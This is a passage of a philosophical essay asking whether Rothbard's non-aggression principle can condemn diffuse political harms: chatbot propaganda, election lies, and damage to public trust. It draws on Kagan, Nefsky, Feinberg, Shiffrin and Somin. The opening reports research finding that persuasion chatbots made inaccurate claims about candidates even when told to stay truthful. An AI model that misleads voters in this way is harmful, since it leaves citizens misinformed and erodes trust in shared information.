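If rival campaigns both use chatbots that exaggerate, the election result might barely change while voters end up wrong about both candidates. They might also be more wrong about one candidate than the other. Lin and colleagues found that models supporting Trump made less accurate statements than models supporting Harris, and report the same tendency for right-wing candidates more generally. Vargiu and Nai, quoted by Nature Asia, warn that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

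Propaganda could also make people trust elections, the news or one another less. Someone who learns that a contractor invented a thousand supporters of a war might start to doubt the real ones, even if her own view of the war doesn't change. None of these experiments took trust in elections as its main outcome, and view counts don't measure it, so the estimate of 20 to 2,450 votes leaves trust out. An operation that persuades nobody might still damage trust once people hear about it, perhaps more through news reports of its discovery than through its posts.

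## Counting harm that is spread thinly over many people

Suppose the invented bribery story changes 2,450 votes, the high estimate for a chatbot campaign aimed at ten million voters, and the worse candidate wins because of it. Ten million people get a worse government, but none of them can prove that the story harmed them. Harm like this is diffuse, meaning that it falls on so many people that each loses little, or that nobody can trace a loss to a particular act. Diffuseness is a poor explanation for why the non-aggression principle permits political lies like this one, though a critic might offer it on the grounds that a rule that protects particular people can't protect a crowd. That explanation does fit some kinds of pollution.

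### Small losses, unknown victims and acts that change nothing

"Diffuse harm" covers three difficulties that don't always occur together. One is that an act may do its victim almost no harm. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky retells Derek Parfit's example of a machine with a thousand settings that sends current through a victim. Each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up one notch. The victim can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, but at the last setting he is in agony. Everyone knows who the victim and the torturers are, yet each torturer can say that his own notch did no harm.

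Pollution can cause enormous loss without anyone knowing who suffered it. Suppose 1,000 people in a city would get lung cancer this year anyway, and gas from a factory causes another 100 cases. If doctors can't tell the two groups apart, each of the 1,100 patients has a one-in-eleven chance of being one of the factory's victims, and none can show that the factory caused his cancer.

A single vote or message usually has no effect on the result of an election. If a candidate wins by 50,000 votes, someone who persuaded one neighbour to switch sides has made no difference to who governs.

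When a thief takes one cent from each of ten million bank accounts, the only difficulty in counting the harm is that each loss is small. He gets $100,000, the bank's records list every victim, and each cent would have stayed in its account if he hadn't taken it. Rothbard would readily condemn him. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he argued that spitting in someone's face or pulling off his hat is a legal wrong even if it does no real damage, and he approved of an English judge's remark from 1704 that "the least touching of another in anger is a battery". If he refused to count a voter's small loss as a wrong, he did so for some reason other than its size.

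### The expected harm of one message and of a campaign

People who judge acts by their likely results can put a number on a message that will probably change nothing. They use a simple formula:

expected harm = chance of tipping the result × total loss if the result tips

Suppose that in an election with ten million voters, forecasters think either candidate could win by up to 500,000 votes, with every margin in that range equally likely. Moving one voter from the better candidate to the worse one shifts the margin by two votes, so it has a two-in-a-million chance of changing the result. If the worse candidate's victory would cost each of ten million people $100, the total loss is $1 billion, and each changed vote has an expected harm of $2,000.

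Suppose a message has a one-in-1,000 chance of changing its reader's vote. The table compares this message with campaigns that change 20 and 2,450 votes, the low and high estimates for the chatbot.

| | Votes changed | Chance of tipping the result | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One message to one voter | 0.001 on average | 2 in 1 billion | $2 |
| Campaign, low estimate | 20 | 40 in 1 million | $40,000 |
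| Campaign, high estimate | 2,450 | 4,900 in 1 million | $4.9 million |

The $100 loss, the range of margins and the message's one-in-1,000 chance are all made up, so only the method deserves any trust. It shows how a harm can be large in total but tiny for each person. A loss of $4.9 million divided among ten million people is 49 cents each.

The answer depends heavily on what people know about the race. If polls made it certain that one candidate would win by at least a million votes, even the larger campaign would have no chance of changing the result, and its expected harm would be zero.

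A more serious limitation is that the calculation gives the same result for true and false messages. An accurate leaflet that persuades someone to vote for the worse candidate also does $2,000 of expected harm. Someone who has no idea which candidate is worse should expect the harm and benefit of a changed vote to cancel out. An AI system will often be in that position, or its developer will want it to act as if it were. To use the formula against propaganda in particular, a critic would have to count something other than the election result, such as the false beliefs themselves.

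### Kagan's argument and Nefsky's objections

Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) defends this kind of reasoning on behalf of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. His main example is a shopper who buys a chicken from a butcher who orders a crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. This means 24 out of 25 purchases make no difference to any chicken, but the shopper doesn't know whether hers is one of them. She has a one-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so on average her purchase leads to an order for one chicken. The blog post *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) makes the same calculation.

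Kagan calls these triggering cases and gives a general version of the argument. Suppose n people act, and together they do harm B and get benefits g. If each has a one-in-n chance of triggering the harm, one person's act has an expected harm of B/n and a benefit of g/n. So if the group does more harm than good, each person's act also does more harm than good on average.

He accepts that the argument fails when people have special information. A shopper who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day would know that her purchase, the 67th, would trigger nothing. A voter in a safe seat is in much the same position. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky uses a similar point from the philosopher Mark Budolfson, that facts about the buffers in a supply chain can make a shopper unusually confident that she is nowhere near a threshold. In *The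 inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), Budolfson rejects the reply that Kagan and others give to such cases.

Elections suit Kagan's argument better than climate change does. Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* reports Budolfson's argument that if one car trip pushed emissions over a dangerous threshold, somebody else's trip would have done so a moment later anyway. Nefsky replies that emissions might peak exactly at a threshold, but she thinks this very unlikely. In an election, nobody can vote after the polls close, so one changed vote can decide the result.

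The torturers are a harder case for Kagan, because no notch on the dial seems to be a trigger. He replies by imagining that someone asks the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. At zero the victim says no. If no setting felt different from the one before it, he would keep saying no all the way to the thousandth, where he is in agony. So at least one notch must make a difference he can feel, even if he wouldn't notice it when comparing only that setting with the one before. Kagan concludes that truly imperceptible steps can't add up to a perceptible harm.

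Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks Nefsky's 2011 reply to Kagan exposed serious flaws in his argument without showing that his conclusion is false. Gunnemyr argues that the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every case of this sort, but that crossing it may be imperceptible. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing the threshold might do no harm. Nye, writing about people's ecological footprints, defends expected-harm reasoning and argues that it works even when there is no precise fact about whether an outcome is harmful.

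This dispute is less of a problem for lies than for pain. Pain that nobody feels is hard to make sense of, but people can easily become more mistaken without feeling any different. A voter who sees the same false story fifty times may go from doubting it to believing it without noticing any single step. Kagan himself allows that harms outside a person's experience may come in imperceptible amounts.

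Nefsky also has an objection that applies even if every act has some chance of doing harm. She compares Ms. Lavish, who drives a gas-guzzling SUV along a scenic road most Sundays for fun, with Ms. Green, who hardly ever drives but occasionally takes an old car to the woods to hike. A single trip by each could produce the same emissions and pleasure. If the expected harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure, Ms. Lavish does nothing wrong on any Sunday. If it is large enough, Ms. Green's rare trip is wrong too. Nefsky finds both results implausible.

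Political messages raise the same problem. In the example, each misleading post does $2 of expected harm, whether it comes from a professional who sends them every day or a volunteer who sends one in her life. A critic who thinks $2 is enough to condemn the professional's post must also condemn the volunteer's.

Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks what puts an act in the set if it makes no difference to the harm. One answer, which she takes from Christopher Kutz, is that people belong to a group when they intend to do their part in a joint project. This answer covers volunteers in a coordinated campaign better than strangers who each happen to share a false story. Nefsky doubts that it explains why taking part is wrong when the act changes nothing.

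Whatever the right answer about groups, the contractor with a thousand invented citizens can't use the torturers' excuse, because he makes every small contribution to the harm himself. An AI developer is in a similar position when it chooses a refusal rule, since the rule covers every similar request. If 500,000 users each asked for a message in favour of the worse candidate, and each message had an expected harm of $2, a rule that permitted them all would have an expected harm of $1 million. If half of the messages favoured the other side, their effects on the result would roughly cancel out, but the readers of both sets might still end up misinformed.

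### Rothbard on smoke and invisible gas

Rothbard would have rejected all of these sums. In his article on air pollution, he argued that costs and risks are subjective, so nobody can add them up across people into a meaningful figure for "social" cost or risk. On that view, the $1 billion loss in the election example doesn't exist. He wanted courts to ask whether plaintiffs could prove that the defendant had physically invaded their person or property.

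He thought plaintiffs should have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt even when they were asking only for money, because a judgment against the defendant is still a use of force. He considered convicting someone on 51% of the evidence scarcely better than chance. He also rejected statistics as proof of cause. Lung cancer is more common among smokers, but many smokers never get it and many patients never smoked, so a wife with lung cancer couldn't win a case against her husband for smoking. None of the 1,100 patients in the factory example would win either.

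When another writer complained that victims of pollution can almost never prove which emitter harmed them, Rothbard answered that if this is true, "we must assent uncomplainingly". He thought it better to let an aggressor escape than to use force against someone who might be innocent.

Rothbard didn't always require plaintiffs to prove damage, though. He treated smoke, bad smells and anything else that people can see, smell or touch as an invasion in itself. Gases that nobody can sense were, to him, like radio waves, which cross everyone's land without interfering with anyone's use of it. Both count as an invasion only if someone proves that they are harmful and that a particular emitter harmed a particular victim. He also made an exception for polluters who got there first. An airport that has been making noise over empty land has a right to keep making that much noise, and people who later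 build houses nearby can't complain unless it gets louder.

Rothbard's conditions for proof can prohibit a minor harm while allowing a serious one. Smoke from a neighbour's bonfire counts as an invasion as soon as it drifts into the garden next door, while an odourless gas that gives 100 people cancer every year can be released indefinitely. A post on Econlib argues that these conditions destroyed, in practice, Rothbard's own earlier hard line against pollution.

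### Forbidding every risk or none

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, argues that the principle's ban on pollution is far too broad. If sending smoke onto someone's property is aggression, then so are driving, smoking and lighting a fire at home, however useful they are. He makes a similar argument about risk, using an example from David Friedman. A man loads one bullet into a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone's head and pulls the trigger. Most people think he does wrong even if the gun doesn't fire. But nearly everything people do puts others at some risk, including flying a plane over a town. Zwolinski thinks the principle must either allow all risks until they cause harm or allow none.

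Rothbard argues that pointing the revolver is an immediate threat, so a victim who sees it may defend himself before anyone knows whether the chamber is loaded. This argument doesn't cover the plane, because its pilot threatens nobody. Rothbard said that life is always risky and that people should bear the risk of other people's non-aggressive acts. That is close to permitting every risk not deliberately aimed at someone else.

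Robert Nozick looked for a middle way in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself violates them, and he found it hard to see how a theory of natural rights could draw that line in a principled way. He proposed allowing some acts that cross other people's boundaries if those people are compensated, and banning some risky acts if the people disadvantaged by the ban are compensated. For instance, a society that stopped someone with epilepsy from driving would owe them compensation for the disadvantage.

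The philosopher Peter Railton argued in "Locke, Stock, and Peril" (1985) that if property rights are boundaries nobody may cross without permission, they forbid a vast range of ordinary activity, because pollution and risk cross boundaries everywhere. A theorist can relax the rule, but then has to weigh what people gain against what others lose, which natural rights were supposed to make unnecessary.

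Zwolinski makes the same point with small invasions that bring large benefits. Drawing on David Hume, he asks whether it would be wrong to scratch someone's finger to save the whole world. A political version would be to fine the person who wrote the bribery story one dollar if that would prevent $4.9 million in expected harm. Rothbard would have to forbid the fine as aggression, whether the harm fell on one person or ten million.

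### Joint liability, shares and class claims

Rothbard's article offers libertarians part of a remedy for diffuse physical harm. He held that when aggressors act together, each is liable for all of the damage, because otherwise each could reduce what he owed by recruiting more accomplices. If the thousand torturers planned their work together and did $1 million of damage, the victim could collect all of it from any one of them, without proving what a single notch did.

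If a thousand strangers each turned the dial without knowing about the others, Rothbard would divide the damage according to how much each had caused. The victim would have to prove each share, and a current too weak to feel might not count as an invasion without proof of harm. Mortellaro attributes to Walter Block the idea that acts which invade nothing on their own can't combine into an invasion, and calls it "Block's Paradox." He answers it with the example of a man who aims a gun at a blind person and then pulls the trigger. Aiming the gun threatens nobody because the victim doesn't know about it, and pulling a trigger is harmless at a shooting range, but together the two acts are murder. Harmless acts can clearly add up to an invasion, though in this example the invasion is physical, since a bullet enters the victim's body.

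Another possibility is to charge each polluter for a share of the harm. An article from the Mises Institute gives the example of a Mrs. Jones in Fort Lauderdale whose garden floods because of climate change. If Chevron caused 3.5% of the effect, it might owe 3.5% of the damage, or $350 on a $10,000 repair. The article then objects to this solution, citing Rothbard's requirement of strict proof. Gesang's *Utilitarianism and Heuristics* describes a similar calculation for individuals, which multiplies the total harm by a person's share of total emissions. This calculation ignores the probability that one person's emissions change anything, so it doesn't measure expected harm.

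Kagan rejects dividing responsibility into shares for that reason. If five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough, each gets credit for five lives, even a rescuer who made no difference and could have saved someone else instead. Shares would work especially badly for propaganda, because a campaign that published 1% of all misleading posts would be responsible for 1% of the damage even if nobody read its posts.

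For the cancer patients, paying by shares would at least produce the right total. Suppose each of the 1,100 patients suffers a loss of $1.1 million. If the factory pays every patient one-eleventh of that, or $100,000, it pays $110 million, which equals the loss of the 100 people it harmed. But the other 1,000 patients receive money for an injury the factory didn't cause, and the 100 it harmed get far too little. Rothbard would object to both results.

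He also rejected class actions that bind people who never agreed to join them. In his view, 50 residents of Los Angeles could sue a polluter together, but they couldn't sue on behalf of the whole city. He approved when a court threw out a suit against 293 companies on behalf of more than seven million people in Los Angeles County. He held that only a victim, or the victim's heirs and assigns, may bring a case.

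The word "assigns" allows a solution that Rothbard didn't explore. All 1,100 patients could transfer their claims to a single fund and agree to split whatever it recovered. The fund would then own the 100 valid claims, though nobody could identify them. If medical research proved beyond a reasonable doubt that the gas had caused 100 of the cases, the factory would owe the fund $110 million. Rothbard might still insist on knowing which patients it had harmed. But the factory would be paying only for harm it had done, to a fund that collected only for people who had joined.

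He suggested a different solution for car exhaust, where suing each driver for a tiny amount of pollution would be hopeless. If roads were private, the people living beside them could sue the road's owner, who would then have a reason to keep dirty cars off. A social media platform resembles a private road in some ways, and its owner can ban propaganda. But the neighbours can make the road's owner pay because exhaust invades their lungs, and readers have no such claim against the platform.

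### Comparing smoke, libel and propaganda

Pollution and propaganda both spread their harm over many people, but Rothbard treats them differently because only pollution invades anyone's property. The table shows separately whether a harm is spread over many people and whether it invades property.

| | Invades someone's person or property | Invades nobody's person or property |
| --- | --- | --- |
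| Harm falls on one person or a few | A stolen watch | A libel against Jones |
| Harm falls thinly on very many people | Factory smoke | The false claim that a tax will close hospitals |

A case becomes harder to prove further down the table, and there is no case at all once you move to the right. In the article on pollution, Rothbard groups "mere lying" with ingratitude and missed appointments as wrongs that don't justify force, though he makes an exception for a lie that breaks a contract to transfer property.

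If an investigator could trace every effect of every act, she could tell the factory's 100 victims from the other 1,000 patients, and each victim could sue and win. She could also find every voter who believed the hospital claim and calculate how much the resulting government had harmed each citizen. Under Rothbard's rule, those citizens would still have no claim, just as Jones has none even though he can name the liar, prove the lie and show exactly how much it harmed him.

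Rothbard would not consider propaganda a wrong even if its victims could be identified. He permits the bribery story because he doesn't count a false belief, or a loss that follows from other people's false beliefs, as an invasion. The difficulty of identifying victims explains why he would let some deadly pollution continue, but not why he permits propaganda. Anyone who wants to forbid the story has to dispute his premise about false beliefs, and disputing it would help Jones as much as the ten million voters.

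Adding up many small effects doesn't change this. A thousand tiny electric currents in one person's body together cause agony, so the total is an invasion even if no single current is. A million posts together change many minds, but Rothbard thought that people may change one another's minds as much as they like.

### Wider accounts of fraud and causation

The conclusion depends on Rothbard's definition of invasion, and other libertarians define it more broadly. Under Kinsella's theory of fraud, a lie that obtains money counts as an invasion. If a campaign uses a false story to collect one dollar each from a million people, the harm is spread thinly, but under this theory the donors still own their dollars.

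Finding the victims then matters a great deal. If a campaign collected the money in buckets and kept no records, it would be holding $1 million that belonged to other people, but no donor could prove which dollars were hers. People who believed the story but gave nothing would still have no claim, even if they were identified.

A libertarian who bans fraud out of respect for persons, as one blog proposes, could instead say that manipulating people is itself a wrong. Every deceived voter would then be a victim, whether or not she paid anything, and the only obstacle would be working out who was deceived. This account does what the critic wants, but it gives up the requirement that a wrong must involve someone's body or property.

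Under wider accounts of causation, a political lie can also count as aggression, though the victims may not be the people who believed it. Mortellaro discusses an example from Hans-Hermann Hoppe in which an employer orders a worker to come straight to him, knowing there is a hidden trap on the way. Hoppe says Rothbard would not hold the employer liable, because he only spoke, but Adolf Reinach would. Mortellaro, who usually wants to narrow responsibility, agrees that the employer commits aggression.

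Suppose that, just before an election, a health minister learns that a town's water contains a natural poison but announces that the water is safe. Five thousand people drink it, and 200 fall ill. On Hoppe's account, the minister has injured those 200, much as the employer injured the worker. Their injuries are physical, so they would have a claim if they could be identified. If the illness also had other common causes, they would have the same difficulty as the cancer patients in proving what made them ill.

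Kinsella and Tinsley argue that a speaker is responsible for violence he intentionally brings about through others. This account has stranger results if taxation is robbery. Suppose 50 volunteers win a close vote on the $300 school levy by lying that the school's roof is about to collapse. The victims are easy to find in the tax office's records, and each household knows exactly what it has lost.

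Because the volunteers acted together, each of them would be liable under Rothbard's rule for joint aggressors for the full $6 million a year that the levy raises, at least if everyone who paid had objected. This would be so even if no single post decided the vote, and even if the story about the roof had been true. A volunteer who wrote one post could owe as much as the organiser who planned the campaign.

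## Judging harm to elections and public trust, which no one owns

Suppose a county election office texts voters whenever a polling station moves. Residents act on the texts because nearly all of them are genuine. Then campaigns and pranksters start sending fakes. The first few make no difference, but once one text in five is fake, residents ignore them all, including a true one about a flooded polling station. The residents have lost a reliable source of information that nobody owned and that no single fake text destroyed.

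When liars win a vote on a school levy, each household loses $300 of its own money, which is at least a loss of property. A theory based on property is harder to apply to the loss when lies weaken trust in elections, or when the public can no longer tell reliable reports from false ones.

### Private and public harms

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, uses "public harm principle" for the view that the law may prevent harm to society itself as well as to individuals. Unlike private harms, which fall on particular people, public harms damage institutions that everyone relies on. Bribing a judge does public harm even if the bribe doesn't change the verdict.

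Feinberg later described accumulative harms, which come from acts that are each harmless until their number passes a threshold. The fake texts are an example. He distinguished these from aggregative harms, which come from activities such as drinking or owning guns. Most instances of these activities do no harm, but permitting them all increases the total harm, and banning them all stops much harmless conduct. Anonymous political texts in general are probably more like drinking. A ban would stop the fakes, but it would also silence a council employee who wanted to warn voters about her boss.

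The non-aggression principle does not account for the loss of the residents' trust. The election office owns its phone system and the residents own their phones, but nobody owns the residents' willingness to believe the office. Rothbard's argument about Jones applies directly, since public trust in the office is the office's reputation.

Ordinary law recognises some rights that belong to the public. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which opposes using public nuisance law against speech, says that this law traditionally dealt with problems like blocked highways and contaminated waterways. A libertarian could protect a waterway by giving it an owner, who could sue polluters. No one can own public trust, because that would mean owning part of everyone else's mind.

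The idea of harm to society also has a worrying history. Feinberg discusses Patrick Devlin, an English judge who argued that a shared moral code holds a society together and that the law may therefore punish private immorality. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that a society may need some shared morality without needing the one it has now. A similar reply applies to trust. A reporter who exposes a rigged count lowers trust in elections but helps voters. Only trust that people have good reason to hold deserves protection, so a fall in trust doesn't by itself show that anyone has done harm.

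### Pollution of shared knowledge

Philosophers have recently begun to describe this kind of damage as pollution. The book chapter *Epistemic Pollution* argues that people can't check most claims themselves, so they rely on cues about who is an expert and which sources are reliable. Deceivers copy those cues. For example, African news sites published articles credited to an invented scholar, "Dr Manuel Godsin". The articles could mislead readers who believed them, but they also affected readers who saw through them, because a scholar's title is now a little less reliable as a sign of real expertise.

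Several works apply the idea to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that the combined effect of many uses of AI undermines shared knowledge, even though no single use does, partly because people may give up trying to find out what is true. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of a loop in which one AI system reports news and others spread the report, which could contaminate the primary sources that people and AI systems use to check facts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats pollution of the information ecosystem as a separate risk.

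These arguments and expert opinions don't establish how much damage AI has done. The Cato Institute's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation* criticises the common assumption that misinformation is an objectively measurable harm. That criticism is fair when applied to claims about how large the harm is, but some cases would be measurable. For example, the county could count how many voters turned up at the flooded polling station after ignoring a genuine text.

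Even if critics could measure the damage, they would still need to say whom it wrongs. They could give three answers, and each would add something different to the non-aggression principle.

### A wrong to the listener

One answer is that a liar wrongs each person he lies to. An essay on congressman George Santos in The Conversation (2023) gives a Kantian version, in which lying to someone treats her as a tool for the liar's purposes. The polling-date messages fit this description well, since they keep people from voting by using their wish to vote.

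In *Speech Matters* (2014), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin bases the wrong of lying on the need for reliable communication. She argues that people must understand one another to meet their moral duties, and that they can do so only if they can reasonably trust what others say about their own minds. They need this trust most during a conflict, which they may otherwise have to settle by force. A liar presents as true something she doesn't believe, and if everyone accepted her reason for doing so, nobody could reasonably trust what speakers said. Shiffrin concludes that lying is inconsistent with a trust that every moral person must want to preserve.

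*Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (Shiffrin, 2019) argues that the wrong of a lie doesn't depend on whether the listener believes it, or even on whether the liar means to deceive. The argument doesn't add up effects across people or predict consequences, so Rothbard's objections to adding up losses don't apply to it. On this view, a lie to one voter is wrong even if no one can show that it changed an election.

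Adding Shiffrin's view to the non-aggression principle would give everyone a right not to be lied to. That right would cover the bribery story, the hospital claim, the false polling date and the thousand invented citizens. It would also cover many lies that most people excuse. Shiffrin makes exceptions for polite falsehoods to guests and for falsehoods told to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. But according to Simpson's (2015) review of her book, the person who answers the door may only give a false answer about where the victim is, and may not trick the murderer by pretending to help him. Simpson finds this too strict, since if people can rebuild relations with someone who has been violent, they can surely do so with someone who has lied.

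The right wouldn't cover most misleading slogans. Shiffrin treats deception as a more complicated wrong than lying, because it also involves silence, omissions and what the audience can be expected to understand. A leaflet that lists every hospital closure and no openings contains no lie, and neither does a sermon whose preacher believes every word. But Simpson points out that Shiffrin defends free speech as a way to help people develop as thinkers. If dogmatic religious education makes people worse at thinking for themselves, her theory seems to give some reason to restrict it. Simpson isn't sure whether Shiffrin would accept this.

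### A wrong to fellow citizens

Another answer is that a political lie wrongs every citizen by interfering with self-government. *The Ethics of Democratic Deceit* (Edyvane, 2015) recounts how Lyndon Johnson campaigned in 1964 as the candidate of peace although his advisers had told him he would have to escalate the war in Vietnam. The philosopher Sissela Bok argued that Johnson denied voters the chance to accept or reject the escalation.

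Efthymiou argues in *Political Lying in Newey and Bellamy* that consent won by lying doesn't give rulers a right to rule. If this applied to every lie, hardly any government would have that right. Ilya Somin, a libertarian legal scholar, observes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ted Cruz and the use of deception to exploit political ignorance* that few politicians succeed without at some point deceiving voters about their positions. A democrat can't accept that hardly any government is legitimate, though Rothbard could, since he thought the state was illegitimate anyway.

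In *Lies, deception and democracy*, Bellamy (2019) argues that arguments from consent go too far, because no voting procedure can produce everyone's consent to a policy. He instead describes democracy as a system of political equals, and thinks lies are wrong because some citizens use them to manipulate and dominate others. On this view, a voter who saw through the bribery story may still have a complaint, because she has to live under a government that the liar helped to choose by manipulating her neighbours.

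This would add a right to an equal part in choosing the government. The polling-date messages would then be the clearest violation, though they are neither fraud nor incitement under the libertarian theories. The thousand invented citizens would also violate it, because they let one ministry sound like a thousand people.

The limits of this right are unclear. If it guaranteed equal influence, a billionaire who paid for accurate advertisements might violate it too. Bellamy distinguishes spin from lying, but Edyvane thinks people tolerate spin too easily, because spin shows disdain for truthfulness. Some false slogans mislead hardly anyone. According to The Conversation, most people who voted for Donald Trump in 2016 didn't believe that Mexico could be made to pay for a border wall. They took the promise as a sign of his attitude to migration. A rule against false slogans would have forbidden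 the promise, even though these voters learned something accurate about him from it.

An account based on democracy can also justify lies. Edyvane's example is Denis Healey, the British politician who would have had to decide whether to retaliate after a Soviet nuclear attack if the prime minister had been killed. Healey publicly supported nuclear deterrence but later said he wouldn't have given an order to kill 20 million Russians. Edyvane thinks the pretence was justified because the safety of a democracy seemed to depend on it. Libertarians have good reason to be nervous about this argument, since the officials who want to deceive the public would usually decide when democracy required it.

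### Damage that wrongs nobody

A lie might also damage something valuable, such as shared knowledge, without wronging anyone. Feinberg imagines a man who tortures his own animals to death every night, alone in the middle of a 500-acre ranch. On a strict property theory, he is only destroying what he owns. Feinberg rejects that conclusion by counting the animals as victims because they feel pain. Shared knowledge can't feel pain, so someone who wants to protect it for its own sake has to accept that there can be wrongs without victims. Feinberg is wary of punishing such wrongs, and says that "setting things straight" has no clear meaning when there is nobody to compensate.

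The addition to the non-aggression principle would be a duty to avoid damaging what the public relies on to find out the truth. Unlike a ban on lying, this duty wouldn't depend on what the speaker believed. A volunteer who innocently forwards a fake polling notice does as much damage as its author. The duty could also cover people who don't care about truth. Bellamy thinks they do more lasting damage than liars, who at least care enough about the truth to hide it.

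The same feature makes the duty extremely broad. If sincere error counts as pollution, then anyone who thinks a religion is false must consider it a pollutant of shared knowledge, and believers must think the same of atheism. Millar defends a limited version of the duty in *Epistemic obligations and free speech*. He argues that each person has an obligation to avoid unnecessary exposure to misinformation, and that because people can't manage this alone, they share an obligation to restrict its widespread distribution by law. This would spare private conversation, but it could still restrict a church with a television channel, depending on who defined misinformation.

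Liberals who want to widen the idea of harm have this difficulty too. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi call it a scope problem. A definition of harm has to include the cases that should count, but if it includes too much, a principle meant to protect freedom will justify restricting freedom almost anywhere.

### Claims on other people's beliefs

A libertarian can object that nobody has a right to other people's sound beliefs. If a woman had a right to a well-informed electorate, her neighbours would owe it to her to spend time informing themselves, and she could complain when one of them joined a sect or voted on a candidate's looks. But they own their minds and are free to hold unsound beliefs. If they don't owe her sound beliefs, it is hard to see why she should have a claim against somebody who misleads them.

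This objection is strong against a right to live among well-informed people, but much weaker against a right that others not lie. Shiffrin insists that people may keep their thoughts to themselves and need to be truthful only when they choose to speak. Under such a right, only the liar would have a duty, and the neighbours would not have to give up their evenings. A voter can have a claim against whoever sends her neighbours a false polling date without having any claim on how they vote.

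Rothbard would answer that such a duty must still protect some owner's property. His critics deny that every enforceable duty protects property. Neither side can prove its view by pointing to election lies, because they disagree on first principles about what counts as a violation.

### Blaming the power that elections hand out

Followers of Rothbard can also argue that the state does the damage. A soap company that lies to 5.1 million customers can't make another 4.9 million people buy its soap, but 5.1 million voters who believe a lie can tax the other 4.9 million. On this view, the lie is dangerous only because elections give the winners power over the losers, so the remedy is to leave less for elections to decide. They can also say that a citizen who complains that someone has impaired her share in self-government is complaining about losing power over her neighbours that she should never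 have had.

The argument works for election results. If no government could raise a hospital tax, the false claim about hospital closures would do little harm. The argument explains less about lost trust. A society without a state would still need reliable reports about banks, drinking water and epidemics. The private courts Rothbard wanted would also need people to trust their verdicts.

Libertarians also have their own reasons to care about political lies while states exist. Edyvane cites the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that governments tend to hide their illegitimate acts, and that citizens can't check those acts without true information. A public that believes nothing it reads is easier to rob and conscript. A voter may want to use her ballot to stop a tax on her own house, and someone who tricks her into missing the vote takes away one of the few protections she has, even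 if she'd prefer not to need it.

The remaining disagreement is about self-government. Bellamy values an equal say in collective decisions, but someone who regards those decisions as organised aggression will value an equal say in them no more than an equal say in a robbery.

### Voters who have little reason to check

Somin gives a less ideological explanation of why political lies work. Most voters are "rationally ignorant", meaning they know little about politics because learning more would take more effort than it's worth to them.

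The earlier example of an election with ten million voters shows why. Turning one wrong vote into a right one had a two-in-a-million chance of changing the result. If the better candidate's victory was worth $100 to each person, an evening of careful reading would be worth at most $100 × 2/1,000,000, or a fiftieth of a cent, to the reader. The public as a whole would gain $2,000, but nearly all of it would go to other people.

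Politicians take advantage of voters' ignorance. Somin thinks that Ted Cruz misrepresented his record on immigration, and that Barack Obama did the same with his views on same-sex marriage. Neither would probably have tried it with a well-informed electorate. Voters who follow politics are often no better protected, because many behave like sports fans and reject anything that makes their own side look bad. Somin concludes that the underlying problem is widespread ignorance, which goes well beyond the misconduct of individual politicians. Another libertarian, Jason Brennan, sketched a defence of such lies in *The Duty to Lie to Stupid Voters* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2014).

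Somin calls the widespread use of deception troubling, and his explanation doesn't excuse the liars. It also weakens one libertarian defence of them. Child's argument about Jack and the beans assumed that a competent adult who fails to question a claim must accept the result. Jack had good reason to ask questions because he stood to lose a cow, but a voter who would gain a fiftieth of a cent by checking a claim has to rely on other people's honesty.

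Somin also notes that politicians could defend their lies by pointing out that their opponents won't stop lying. Shiffrin rejects this kind of excuse. She doesn't see truthfulness as a benefit that people may withhold from those who don't cooperate, and she thinks other people's bad conduct is no reason to cut off moral relations with them. In any case, a politician who lies because an opponent does is lying to voters, who may have deceived nobody.

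### Who would police the truth

The most practical libertarian objection is that any authority that polices truth will abuse its power, as critics say Singapore's government has done with defamation law. Rational ignorance makes this worse, because voters who don't check candidates' claims won't monitor the censors either. A tax on false speech, like the taxes economists often propose for pollution, would need an official to decide how false each statement was.

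Some who take misinformation seriously share part of this concern. Van Alstyne (2022) argues that a just society is sometimes better off with a system that lets lies pass. Simpson reports that Shiffrin sees no conflict in principle between free speech and laws against lying, but accepts practical reasons for caution, including the risk that governments will abuse such laws.

Libertarians usually prefer to answer lies with more speech. In *Democracy Harms and the First Amendment*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Pearlstein doubts that this works reliably, because people look for sources that their own group shares and don't always give up a false belief when corrected. Fact-checks do reduce false beliefs, as Reynolds reported, so more speech can help, but it works badly against a false polling date that arrives on the morning of the vote.

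The danger of abuse also varies from lie to lie. Anyone can check a polling date against the official notice, but a prediction that a tax will close hospitals depends on budgets that experts may dispute. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy generally supports strong protection for false claims, because people should be modest about what they know, but it would allow liability for negligent or reckless falsehoods that cause foreseeable physical harm. That would cover the minister who said poisoned water was safe, but not the bribery story. How much power people can safely give a court or an election office is largely an empirical question, and someone could change his mind about it without changing his view of rights.

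### Calling a lie wrong without punishing it

Libertarians can avoid the policing problem by saying that a political lie is wrong but that nobody may punish it. Sadowsky's distinction between having a right to do something and acting well allows this position, and Rothbard took it on libel. Other legal traditions also leave some wrongs unpunished. Horder, in *Criminal Fraud and the Toleration of False Political Speech*, points out that not every harmful fraud is a crime, partly because punishing false statements can conflict with freedom of expression.

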